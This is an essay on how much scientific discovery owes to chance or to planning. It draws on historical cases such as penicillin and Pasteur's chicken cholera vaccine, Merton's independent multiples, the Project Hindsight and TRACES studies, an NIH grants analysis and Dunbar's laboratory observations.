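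Fission was an unknown unknown for most of the people working on uranium, but Leo Szilard had already thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year. He knew he needed an element that would give off more neutrons than it absorbed, but he didn't know which one. The discovery of fission in Berlin gave him a candidate, uranium, and within months physicists in Paris and New York had measured enough spare neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

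The American bomb project that followed is a standard example of directed research, but its leaders worked without a finished plan. They paid for several ways of separating the useful form of uranium at once because they could not tell which would work. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the design they had chosen, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. They switched to a design that compressed a ball of plutonium with explosives, and tested it in July 1945. They were able to switch partly because a small group had already been working on the second design.

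### Dattani's three accident stories

In November 2026 Dattani published a re-examination of three famous accidents: the spores that blew in through Fleming's window, the stale broth that led Louis Pasteur to a vaccine against chicken cholera, and Röntgen's glowing screen. She now believes that none of them happened the way people say, though her evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

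The evidence is against the popular story that the penicillin mould blew in through Fleming's window. Fleming gave no source for the spores in his 1929 paper, he first mentioned the window in a 1945 interview, and colleagues testified that it was hardly ever open. Hare thought the mould came from a fungus researcher's laboratory on the floor below. Dattani, who read many of Hare's notes and letters at the Wellcome Library, accepts his reconstruction of the discovery, which involves more luck than the popular story.

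Pasteur's case is the most interesting because his laboratory notebooks survive. Dattani writes that historians have found the key experiments on hens with the cholera microbe "were done deliberately" by Pasteur's assistant Émile Roux, while Pasteur was away for his daughter's wedding. In the usual story, Pasteur made the discovery by accident when he came back from his summer holiday in 1879 and injected hens with a neglected culture of the microbe. The hens fell ill but recovered, and to everyone's surprise they then survived a fresh, deadly culture.

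*Pasteur et le choléra des poules* (Cadeddu, 1985), a study of Pasteur's notebooks, shows that the popular story is wrong. According to a note Pasteur wrote in March 1880, he had asked Roux by letter to regrow four flasks of the chicken cholera microbe. The cultures grew so slowly that Roux thought the microbe had stopped growing, and he injected two hens with a culture left over from July. The hens survived. Eight days later he injected them again with one of the slow cultures, and both died within four days. The famous experiment in which the hens resisted a second dose did not happen that autumn.

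Pasteur took months to get from there to a vaccine. He grew a new culture from the blood of one of Roux's dead hens, then regrew it, chilled it and tested it on batches of birds, with contradictory results. On 30 December he wrote that the idea of vaccinating with an old microbe was vanishing, but on 23 January he wrote that he had demonstrated a vaccine. Cadeddu thinks Pasteur needed more than a year of research to see clearly that oxygen was weakening the microbe. This supports Dattani's complaint that the popular story hides a great deal of systematic work.

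It does not support her claim about Roux's intentions. Cadeddu suggests that Roux was deliberately experimenting with acid broth while alone in the laboratory, but he presents this as a hypothesis that may never be verified, and bases it largely on Roux's independent character. Trehiou (2016), summarising a later transcription of the notebooks, remarks that nobody knows what Roux did that summer. There is also still evidence of an accident, even if the scene with the hens did not happen. On 20 December 1879 Pasteur recorded that someone had mistakenly put the microbe in broth that had turned acid over the holidays. Cadeddu's abstract denies that chance was important in the discovery, but in the article he concedes that Pasteur's note alone can't rule it out.

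Dattani has less evidence on X-rays because Röntgen had his notes burned after his death, and she concludes that the story is "just a hypothesis". But in early January 1896, within days of Röntgen's announcement, a Viennese journalist wrote that Röntgen had noticed the effect by chance. *Father and Son Jointly Announced the Discovery of Röntgen Rays* suggests that the details came from a personal letter Röntgen had sent to his friend Exner. The journalist's account is second-hand and perhaps a little garbled, since it describes fabric around the tube where Röntgen's paper has black cardboard. Still, if the letter was the source, the story came from Röntgen himself, about two months after the event.

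Dattani expects that some discoveries really were accidental, especially in medicine. Besides sildenafil, she cites colchicine, which doctors used against gout for centuries before anyone found that it also worked against cardiovascular disease. Other supposedly accidental discoveries in biology look more methodical. She points to Niko McCarty, who traces green fluorescent protein and nanopore sequencing to systematic trial and error. He also describes how the inventors of optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve cells with light, wrote down exactly what they needed and then listed every way they could think of to get it.

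### How people choose and retell discovery stories

Most of these stories reach us because somebody found them worth telling. *The Structure of Serendipity* (De Rond and Thietart, 2005) examines four discoveries, chosen mainly because several sources described each one, and three of the four won Nobel Prizes. That choice makes sense for studying how discoveries unfold, but it leaves out the accidents that led nowhere, which was Copeland's objection to such collections. Fleming advised that an unusual observation is usually a false alarm. Failed plans are nearly as hard to find, and Ostwald's is on record largely because he was famous and Haber later succeeded.

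Repetition can also make a story look better supported than it is. Cadeddu traced how the chicken cholera story spread. Charles Chamberland, who had worked with Pasteur at the time, wrote about the vaccine in 1883 without mentioning chance. Émile Duclaux gave the dramatic version in 1896, the year after Pasteur died. Pasteur's son-in-law repeated it in 1900, apparently drawing on Duclaux, as did the biographer René Dubos half a century later. William Beveridge then quoted Duclaux in a book on scientific method, using the episode as an example of what chance can do. A reader might mistake these four books for independent accounts. *Scrutiny or public spectacle?*, published by the vaccination funder Gavi, still describes the vaccine as an accident, and the 2020 review *Microbial Resistance Movements* still repeats the story that Fleming's window was open.

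Discoverers are not very reliable witnesses to their own discoveries. In 1944 Fleming warned that after fifteen years it was hard to say what he had been thinking. Two years later he told one audience that he had no idea where the spore came from and another that it had come through the window. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* reports that he and his assistant also disagreed about the source of the bacteria in the lysozyme discovery. Fleming claimed they came from his own nasal fluid when he had a cold, while the assistant thought they had drifted in from the air. Occasionally the problem is forgery rather than faulty memory. *Rectification* finds that a well-known early X-ray picture, signed by Michael Pupin and published in 1931, is a fake.

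Discoverers may also have reasons to keep the real story quiet. In *The trouble with serendipity*, the newsletter version of her column, Dattani (2026) points out that Pasteur sold his inventions and that France did not then allow patents on medicines. The historian Gerald Geison thought Pasteur's method was so simple that rivals could have used it to look for other vaccines.

Retelling can also understate the role of luck. Scientists tidy up their papers so that unplanned work looks planned, and inventors may like to take credit for accidents. When the researcher Rossman asked 259 inventors in the 1930s whether chance had played any part in their inventing, only 75 said yes. So one can't correct for retelling just by assuming there was less luck than people report.

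### Would someone else have found it?

Even a truly accidental discovery might have happened without the accident. If Fleming had thrown the plate away, someone else might have discovered penicillin a few years later. Much of the evidence on this comes from discoveries that several people made independently, which Merton called "multiples".

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and argued that inventions become inevitable once their preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples, the steamboat, which had five claimants, and the electric railway, which had at least six. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

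By 1961, Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which people made the same discovery independently. He noted that the phenomenon had itself been discovered independently and repeatedly since the early nineteenth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that a discovery seems to become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He also argued that many discoveries have only one known discoverer because others working on the same problem tend to stop once a result is published, and their unfinished work leaves no trace.

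The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance alone would produce coincidences like these. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches for one apple at random. The probability that everyone misses a particular apple is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Some apples get one hand and others get several, although no apple is riper than the rest. For a large number of people, the probability that exactly *n* of them reach for the same apple follows the Poisson distribution:

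*P*(*n*) = *μⁿ* × *e*^(−*μ*) / *n*!

Here *μ* is the average number of people per apple, or of discoverers per findable idea. When *μ* is 1, about 37% of ideas go undiscovered, 37% have one discoverer and 26% have more than one. The table repeats the calculation for a much lower average and a higher one.

| Average discoverers per idea (*μ*) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Several people find it | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
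| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 84.3% |

If findable ideas are each discovered once on average, more than four in ten of the discoveries people make are multiples, which are made independently by more than one person, but more than a third of the ideas go unfound. Many ideas can therefore be missed even when the list of multiples is long.

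Price compared the model with Merton's collection, which had 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. Price's thousand apples would give about 184, 61 and 15. Merton's figures alone also give an estimate of *μ*, because in a Poisson distribution the number of triples divided by the number of doubles equals *μ*/3. The result is an average *μ* of about 0.85, which would leave some 43% of ideas unfound. This estimate is shaky, since discoveries with more claimants are more likely to be collected.

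The apple model doesn't refute Ogburn and Thomas. It assumes that the fruit is already on the tree, meaning that the preconditions for discovery are in place, and if *μ* is high enough, nearly every apple gets picked. The disagreement is about how high *μ* is.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. The figure is 2.9% in structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publishing, so teams that were beaten to a result also leave a record. US patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, around 0.02%.

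A rate of 2.5% matches the top row of the table, in which nobody finds 95% of the ideas. That is surely too pessimistic, because researchers who are beaten to an idea often stop before they leave a record, as Merton argued. In another calculation, Clancy finds that if the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks possible for an important idea, it falls to 12%.

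Researchers crowd around ideas that look important. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. This makes a single average misleading. Suppose that half of all ideas attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half 0.1. The overall average is still 1, and the share of ideas found more than once barely changes, from 26% to 29%. But the share that nobody finds rises from 37% to 53%, and about 86% of those undiscovered ideas are in the neglected half. Clancy concludes that the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance nobody can foresee. Unknown unknowns are an extreme case, because nobody has even thought of the question.

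Wars offer a rough test of whether discoveries are inevitable, because they stop researchers on opposing sides from reading each other's work. During the First World War, papers from the two sides grew less similar in topic each year, judging by their titles. American and Soviet mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years before he found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on similar problems. If discoveries were inevitable within a few years, the work of isolated groups should have stayed more similar.

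### What counts as the same discovery

All of these figures depend on how closely two discoveries must match to count as the same. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found multiple efforts behind 105 of them, or 55%. That total includes failures, such as Ostwald's, and plausible descriptions that nobody built, such as a 1926 patent for something like a transistor. Counting only successes and near-successes lowers the number to 72, or 38%. Both percentages are far above Clancy's, probably because the list contains only inventions that turned out to matter.

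A discovery counts as a multiple only if its inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock and Charles Goodyear both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently did so only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Almost anything can also be called a multiple if it is described broadly enough. "The steam turbine" has at least two inventors, Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval, who built different machines. A match is more impressive when it is specific. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both arrived at the sequence now known as the Bernoulli numbers, which is hard to attribute to a loose description.

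How inevitable the four discoveries look depends on how one describes them, though X-rays and fission were probably close to inevitable under any description. Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture of two coins in 1890, but understood it only after Röntgen's announcement. In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić in Paris were already puzzling over a product of irradiated uranium that behaved like a much lighter element. Several chemists were trying to synthesize ammonia, though Haber's particular route may have been less inevitable.

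Penicillin is harder to judge. De Rond and Thietart list several people who had seen moulds hold back bacteria, including Joseph Lister, John Tyndall and Pasteur. In 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, tested a *Penicillium* mould on animals. None of this produced a drug, so without Fleming's plate penicillin would quite possibly have arrived much later. Other antibiotics might not have been delayed as long. In 1939 René Dubos deliberately searched for an antibacterial substance and isolated one from soil bacteria. It was too toxic to inject, but doctors could use it on wounds, and he had found it before the Oxford group published its results with mice.

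## Studies that count unplanned results

Collections of discovery stories can't show how common accidents are, so since the 1960s several groups of researchers have tried counting instead. They take a list of weapons, drugs, papers or grants and work out what share of the items depended on chance or on research with some other aim. Their answers range from 0.3% to 70%, largely because they counted different things.

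### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Defense Department began Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on research had led to better weapons. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons systems and other major equipment, including the Minuteman missile, two torpedoes, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers examined each system for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They traced each new idea to its originator by asking the people who used it where they had got it, then asking that source the same question, and so on.

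The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the work of examining or testing it. A single component might depend on one event or a long chain of them. The teams described 710 events, none earlier than 1945.

Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, *Project Hindsight*, reported that the improvements came from large numbers of innovations working together, and that only 10% of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system. Sherwin and Isenson classed 9% of the events as science and 91% as technology. They distinguished directed basic research, done to solve an assigned problem, from undirected basic research, done to extend scientific knowledge. Undirected science accounted for 0.3% of all events, or about two. According to the final report, 61% of all events were meant to serve the needs of a specific system, and more than 85% of the technological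 events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

The final report is cautious about concluding from these figures that weapons come almost entirely from goal-directed invention. Each team had about three months per system, and by the report's estimate the 710 events were a third to a half of what a fuller search might have found. According to the report, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A search that goes back only to 1945 will miss much of that slower work. Engineers began developing the Bullpup missile in 1954, for example, so the search covered only the nine years of research before that.

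The count of events left out older knowledge, even when engineers clearly relied on it. The launch system for the Polaris missile, for example, was based mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945. The count also left out the laws of Kepler and Newton, which engineers learn as undergraduates, although the report suggests that such teaching is a major benefit of undirected research.

### TRACES

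The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, had reason to dislike Hindsight's result. It commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. Its abstract lists the five innovations in the sample: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a solid.

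TRACES sorted the key events behind each innovation into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development. A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine comparing the two studies describes the TRACES history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory. The history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, and ends when computer makers began using ferrites in the early 1950s. Across the five innovations, about 70% of the events were non-mission research.

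| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems | Five civilian innovations |
| Unit of counting | A new idea and the work of testing it | A key event in research or development |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Meaning of "undirected" | Not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission | Done for the sake of understanding, without special regard for its use |
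| Undirected share | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the two studies disagree

Critics mostly faulted Hindsight for its short look-back period. TRACES figures cited in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine allow an estimate of how much this mattered. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

Suppose TRACES had counted 100 events, of which 70 were non-mission and 30 were mission-oriented research or development. Excluding events more than 20 years before the innovation would leave 21 of the 70. It would leave about 19 of the 30 if all were mission-oriented research, and all 30 if all were development work within those 20 years. The non-mission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is still far above 0.3%, so the look-back period can't be the whole explanation.

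The choice of what to trace probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Hindsight looked for differences between a weapon and its predecessor, so it did not count anything the two shared, however important. Older and more general knowledge is especially likely to be shared. For example, the second Minuteman missile needed the same physics as the first. TRACES chose innovations that were new in themselves, so everything that led to them could count.

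The two studies also defined undirected research differently. Hindsight found that many systems depended on work in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems engineers were facing. Hindsight could count such work as directed because it belonged to a mission agency's programme. TRACES called research "mission-oriented" only if it was meant to inform a specific application, so on a strict reading some of the same work would have been non-mission. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's.

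TRACES was biased in the other direction, because it stopped counting once the innovation appeared. Hindsight kept counting through development, and found that about 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% of those for the second Minuteman came after development had started. Events that late are mostly attempts to solve an already defined problem, so leaving them out raises the share of undirected events.

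The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends Hindsight's 20-year limit on the grounds that the number of events fell sharply towards the early end of the period. If important research had been done just before the period began, one might expect the number to stay high. This is some evidence for the limit, but Hindsight relied on people searching old files and their memories, and they would have found recent work easier to trace.

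Each agency's study favoured the kind of research that the agency paid for. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, an early version of Hindsight said that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the systems. After the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern, a later version softened this to say that recent science had contributed most when "the effort was oriented".

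Both studies also gave every event the same weight, so the discovery behind the transistor counted as much as a small improvement to a fuel.

### Comroe and Dripps on medical advances

The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps applied the same approach to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). With the help of specialists, they chose ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. They identified 529 key articles that had made these advances possible, with no 20-year limit on an article's age.

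Comroe and Dripps judged that 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented, because their authors had expressed no interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. They also classed about 62% as basic research, because the authors were trying to find out how something worked. The second figure is higher because it includes scientists who studied a mechanism in order to cure a disease, so it does not measure the share of undirected research.

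Even 41% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all medical research had no clinical aim. If that share was also about 41%, non-clinical research was no more likely than clinical research to produce a key article. Hindsight made this kind of comparison for funding. The Defense Department had paid for about $10 billion of the $16 billion the country spent on relevant research, or roughly 60%, but it had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the work its weapons used.

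The choice of key articles also depended heavily on the judgement of Comroe and Dripps. Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study in 2003 and concluded that its method was unreliable. When they used citations to trace advances in the care of newborns, they classed between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic.

These three studies examined whether research had a practical target, which is only one of the four questions contained in "luck or planning". None of them measured luck. A physiologist with no interest in disease may find exactly what she set out to find, and a weapons engineer may solve his problem by accident.

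### Counting reports of chance

Juan Miguel Campanario counted cases of serendipity more directly in *Using Citation Classics to Study the Incidence of Serendipity in Scientific Discovery* (1996). He read 205 short commentaries in which scientists looked back on their own highly cited papers. In 17 commentaries (8.3%), the scientist mentioned some kind of serendipity.

That figure is probably too low. The scientists were describing how their papers came about and could easily have left out a lucky accident. When Rossman asked inventors directly about chance, 29% said it had played a part. The groups and the questions differ (an inventor could say yes because of one accident in a whole career), but people seem likely to report more luck when asked about it.

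Drugs are easier to list than discoveries. In *Serendipity in Anticancer Drug Discovery* (2012), Emily Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues searched the histories of 1,437 drugs on the market for chance events.

| What they counted | Number of drugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance event in the laboratory | 31 of 1,437 | 2.2% |
| Chance observation in patients | 53 of 1,437 | 3.7% |
| Chemical derivative of one of these drugs | 263 of 1,437 | 18.3% |
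| All of the above | 347 of 1,437 | 24.1% |
| All of the above, cancer drugs only | 31 of 88 | 35.2% |

About 6% of the drugs had a serendipitous origin of their own. The 24% total also includes derivatives, which chemists usually make on purpose by altering an existing drug. If penicillin is counted as serendipitous, for example, the total also includes every later penicillin that someone designed from it. The total is a reasonable measure of how many drugs can be traced to a few accidents, but it overstates the share that people discovered by accident.

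The range that *Varsity* reported probably runs from Campanario's 8.3% to the 35% for cancer drugs. If so, the low end is the share of scientists who volunteered a story about luck, and the high end is the share of cancer drugs that trace back to a chance discovery.

The drug count is also only as good as the published histories behind it, which may overstate or understate the role of luck.

### The study of NIH grants

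The largest count of unplanned results does not rely on stories of discovery. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, has argued since the 1940s that it is hard to aim research at a particular disease. In 1946 the first head of its grants programme wrote that in research "the bypaths often lead to more important findings than do the roads". Members of Congress and patients' groups have often wanted more money for particular diseases, which makes sense only if research on a disease mostly helps people who have it.

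Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, compared what the NIH paid for with what the funded researchers published. Since 2008 the NIH has assigned its grants to categories, which now number 293 and include diseases, conditions and fields of research. Grants in the study have about six categories on average. The NIH does not categorise the resulting publications, so the team trained 11 machine-learning algorithms on grant abstracts and the categories the NIH had chosen for them. They tested the algorithms on grant abstracts they had held back, then used the best one to categorise the publications from their abstracts.

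They called a publication's category "unexpected" if the grant did not share it. For example, if the NIH assigned a grant to diabetes and kidney disease, and the program assigned a resulting paper to diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease, then heart disease would be the one unexpected category out of three. This is only a rough test for Walpolian serendipity, in which researchers aim at one problem and solve another.

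The sample contained 715,961 different papers and 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016. The study counted a paper once for every grant that supported it, which gave a total of 1,251,826 publications.

| Measure | Original categories | Similar categories grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a publication's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
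| Publications with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Some categories are nearly identical, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers sorted the categories into 32 clusters based on which ones tended to appear on the same grants. A paper that moved from one category to another within a cluster no longer counted as unexpected.

They also checked how much the program's mistakes might have inflated the results. When they randomly dropped unexpected categories at the rate the program tended to assign each one wrongly, 70% fell to 66% and 58% fell to 55%. Separately, two experts assigned diseases by hand to 38 pairs of grants and papers, without knowing which grant went with which paper. Their categories matched the program's finding in 18 of the 19 pairs where it had found an unexpected disease, and differed from it in four of the 19 where it had found none.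 The program therefore seems to recognise a change of subject fairly well, though 38 pairs is a small sample.

### Basic, applied and targeted grants

Vannevar Bush's argument implies that basic research should produce more surprises than applied research. Aslan and colleagues tested this by comparing grants that had a disease category with grants that did not, and grants that the NIH classed as clinical research with those it did not. They also compared ordinary grants with those from "requests for applications", in which the NIH sets aside money for a narrow subject and invites proposals. The table gives the differences in percentage points after allowing for the grant's size, its number of categories, the institute that funded it and several other features.

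| Type of grant | At least one unexpected category | At least one, grouped | Average unexpected share | Average share, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease-oriented | 0.0 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| Clinical | +2.6 | +2.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| From a targeted call | +4.4 | +4.7 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

The evidence for Bush's view is weak. Disease-oriented and clinical grants had a slightly lower share of unexpected categories, but clinical grants were more likely to have at least one. The results also varied with the sample. Among grants of the NIH's main type for projects that researchers propose themselves, those with a disease category showed no reliable difference in average share, while clinical grants averaged 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points lower.

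Targeted calls produced more unexpected categories on every measure, the opposite of what critics of targeting would predict. The difference is small and may not be caused by targeting. Researchers might describe their existing interests in terms that fit a call, win the grant and then publish much of what they would have published anyway. The study cannot distinguish this from calls leading researchers into new subjects. Still, its results make it hard to argue that research can't spread to other topics when a funder specifies one.

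### What an unexpected category measures

An unexpected category means only that a paper's abstract covers a subject that the NIH did not assign to the grant. The researcher may have planned to study that subject from the start but left it out of the grant abstract, because these abstracts are short and applicants have reason to emphasise whatever the funder cares about. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of medical research that came about by accident. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a result they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators or others in the field, and suggest interviews to find out.

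Their results depend on how the grant is described. Each additional category on a grant lowered the chance of an unexpected category by 1.7 percentage points, or by 2.7 points when similar categories were grouped. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a grant that lists more categories leaves fewer that could be unexpected.

Counting a paper once for each of its grants could also make expected results look unexpected. Judging by the figures, each paper appears with about 1.75 grants on average. Suppose a scientist has one grant for diabetes and another for heart disease, and writes a paper on heart disease in diabetics. Heart disease would be unexpected under the diabetes grant, and diabetes under the heart disease grant, so the paper would count as unexpected twice, even if the two grants together covered its topic exactly.

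The measure misses Mertonian serendipity, in which researchers find what they were looking for by an unplanned route. If a researcher working on breast cancer accidentally left a dish near a window and discovered a new treatment for breast cancer as a result, the paper's categories would match the grant's.

A result in an unexpected category is not necessarily important either. The researchers repeated their calculations using only the 10%, 5% and 1% of papers with the most citations for their field and year, and the main figures changed by 1.4% at most. By this measure, bypaths were about as common among influential papers as among the others. This does not support the 1946 claim that bypaths often lead to the more important findings, though citations are a poor guide to medical value.

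People who favour targeting can also cite these data in support. Only 13% of publications had only unexpected categories, so 87% stayed at least partly within the area the NIH had funded. The study is good evidence of how often medical research spreads beyond its official subject, but much weaker evidence of how often the results surprise anyone.

### From one disease to treatments for another

Company patents are closer to treatments than publications are. Bhaven Sampat, an economist who also worked on the NIH grants study, joined Pierre Azoulay and colleagues to estimate how NIH funding affects the number of patents that drug and biotechnology companies obtain. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), they found that more than half of the resulting patents were outside the disease area of the original funding.

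This is in some ways stronger evidence than the 70% figure. The researchers defined a disease area broadly, by which NIH institute had paid for the research, so a result had to be further from the original research area to count. A company that applies for a patent also thinks the result might be worth money. But most patented compounds never become approved drugs, and a patent in another disease area need not involve an accident. A cancer institute may pay for work on how cells divide, and its scientists may already know that other diseases involve dividing cells too. Such research is hard to target at one disease even when its results are expected.

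## Researchers at work and how they are funded

Grant records and patents can't show whether a result surprised the people who obtained it. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar checked by spending a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recording what the scientists told each other.

### What Dunbar recorded

Dunbar reports in *How scientists think* that many of the new ideas came up at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others question them. He interviewed presenters about their hypotheses before the meeting, taped it, and interviewed them again afterwards. Transcribers with a background in biology typed up the tapes, and independent coders classified what people had said. Over the year he followed 19 projects.

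Dunbar's study of working laboratories avoids two weaknesses of discovery stories, which rely on memory and favor projects that succeeded. Scientists often couldn't remember how they had arrived at a concept, and they rarely recalled the analogies they had used in a meeting once it was over. Dunbar also chose his projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. Of the four he followed in one laboratory, two led to discoveries (one of them during a meeting he was taping), one failed and one had made little progress. The laboratories were not typical, however, because he picked scientists with a reputation for innovative work.

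*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, gives the fullest count. It covers 165 experiments that scientists in three of the laboratories discussed at 12 meetings.

| Stage | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | 417 | |
| Results that contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 | 53% of results |
| Surprises that the scientists first blamed on the method | 196 | 88% of surprises |
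| Surprises they followed up | 154 | 69% of surprises |
| Surprises that happened again | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Repeated surprises they then explained with a theory | 51 | 61% of those that happened again |

These scientists usually began by suspecting a mistake in the method, such as the wrong incubation temperature, whereas KEKADA, the program modelled on Krebs, takes any surprise as its next problem. They explained in interviews that experiments often go wrong, and the figures mostly support this. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 apparently did not happen again, and they still blamed the method for 33 of those that did. By their own judgement, about two-thirds of these surprises were errors of some kind.

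Fugelsang and colleagues found similar caution in 32 volunteers. They read an account of how a red pill worked, looked at 40 cases of people who had taken a red or a blue pill, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. When the account made an effect plausible, strong evidence raised the volunteers' ratings by 2.03 points more than weak evidence did. When the account made an effect implausible, the difference was 1.27 points. By the fortieth case, the account's plausibility no longer reliably affected how they used the evidence.

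The figure of 53% depends on how experiments without a prediction are treated. In the 2004 count, every result was classed as consistent or inconsistent with what the scientists expected. In an earlier analysis of four meetings in one laboratory, Dunbar used a third category, "exploratory", for experiments that scientists ran just to see what would happen. He counted 22 expected results, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory. Surprises were therefore 26% of all the results, or 45% of those that somebody had predicted. He had chosen this laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected findings, so neither figure is a good estimate for science in general. The exploratory experiments were a small-scale form of undirected exploration within projects that had a goal.

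People at those four meetings talked far more about the unexpected results than about the expected ones. Coders counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results and 23 about the 22 expected ones, and 12 of the unexpected results led someone to propose a new hypothesis. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a master's thesis that Dunbar supervised, reports the same pattern from four meetings of an immunology laboratory. These were probably the same meetings, so the thesis is not independent support. Scientists did ignore some surprises, mainly early in a project, when the result contradicted only a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working.

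Most of these surprises were probably unexpected answers to questions the researchers had asked, rather than unknown unknowns. A biologist might, for example, expect a gene to increase a protein and find that the gene reduces it. The counts don't separate such cases from results that raised a question nobody had thought of. They may also overstate how often experiments produce surprises, since researchers have good reason to bring puzzling results to meetings, where colleagues can help.

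### How planned controls expose anomalies

Dunbar told Times Higher Education that there is some truth in the idea of accidental discovery but also "a large myth", because laboratories have developed ways of dealing with unexpected findings. One of these is the control, a part of the experiment included for comparison. Baker and Dunbar (2000), in *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery*, studied how biologists used two kinds. A baseline control leaves out the thing being tested, so the scientist expects to see no effect. A known standard control uses a sample whose result the scientist already knows.

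The two controls help her interpret an anomaly. If the known standard gives the wrong result, she has reason to distrust the whole experiment. If the standard gives the right result but the baseline shows an effect, her hypothesis may be wrong.

The immunologist Caetano Reis e Sousa described a recent example to The Scientist, a life-science magazine. His team at the Francis Crick Institute was studying how the immune system detects damaged tissue, and had engineered mice that lacked a protein called Gc globulin. These mice resisted tumours, and ordinary mice that lived with them became resistant too. Mice pass on gut bacteria by eating each other's droppings. The team transplanted droppings between mice and found that the bacteria affected resistance. Gc globulin is better known as vitamin D binding protein, so the team also tried a diet rich in vitamin D, which made mice more resistant.

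The team had not planned to find a link between vitamin D, gut bacteria and cancer, and they noticed something odd only because they knew how ordinary mice should respond to tumours. They were also lucky to have housed the two kinds of mice together, since the effect might not have shown up otherwise. Some unplanned findings therefore depend on the controls in planned experiments.

Reis e Sousa credits grants that left him free to pursue the anomaly. Wendy Ross, a psychologist who studies serendipity, told the magazine that time, space and resources seem to matter, but that there is still little evidence that an open mind makes people follow up such observations.

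### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Mice that lack a chosen gene exist partly because Mario Capecchi ignored his funder's advice. In 1980 he asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and within four years had strong evidence that it could work. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

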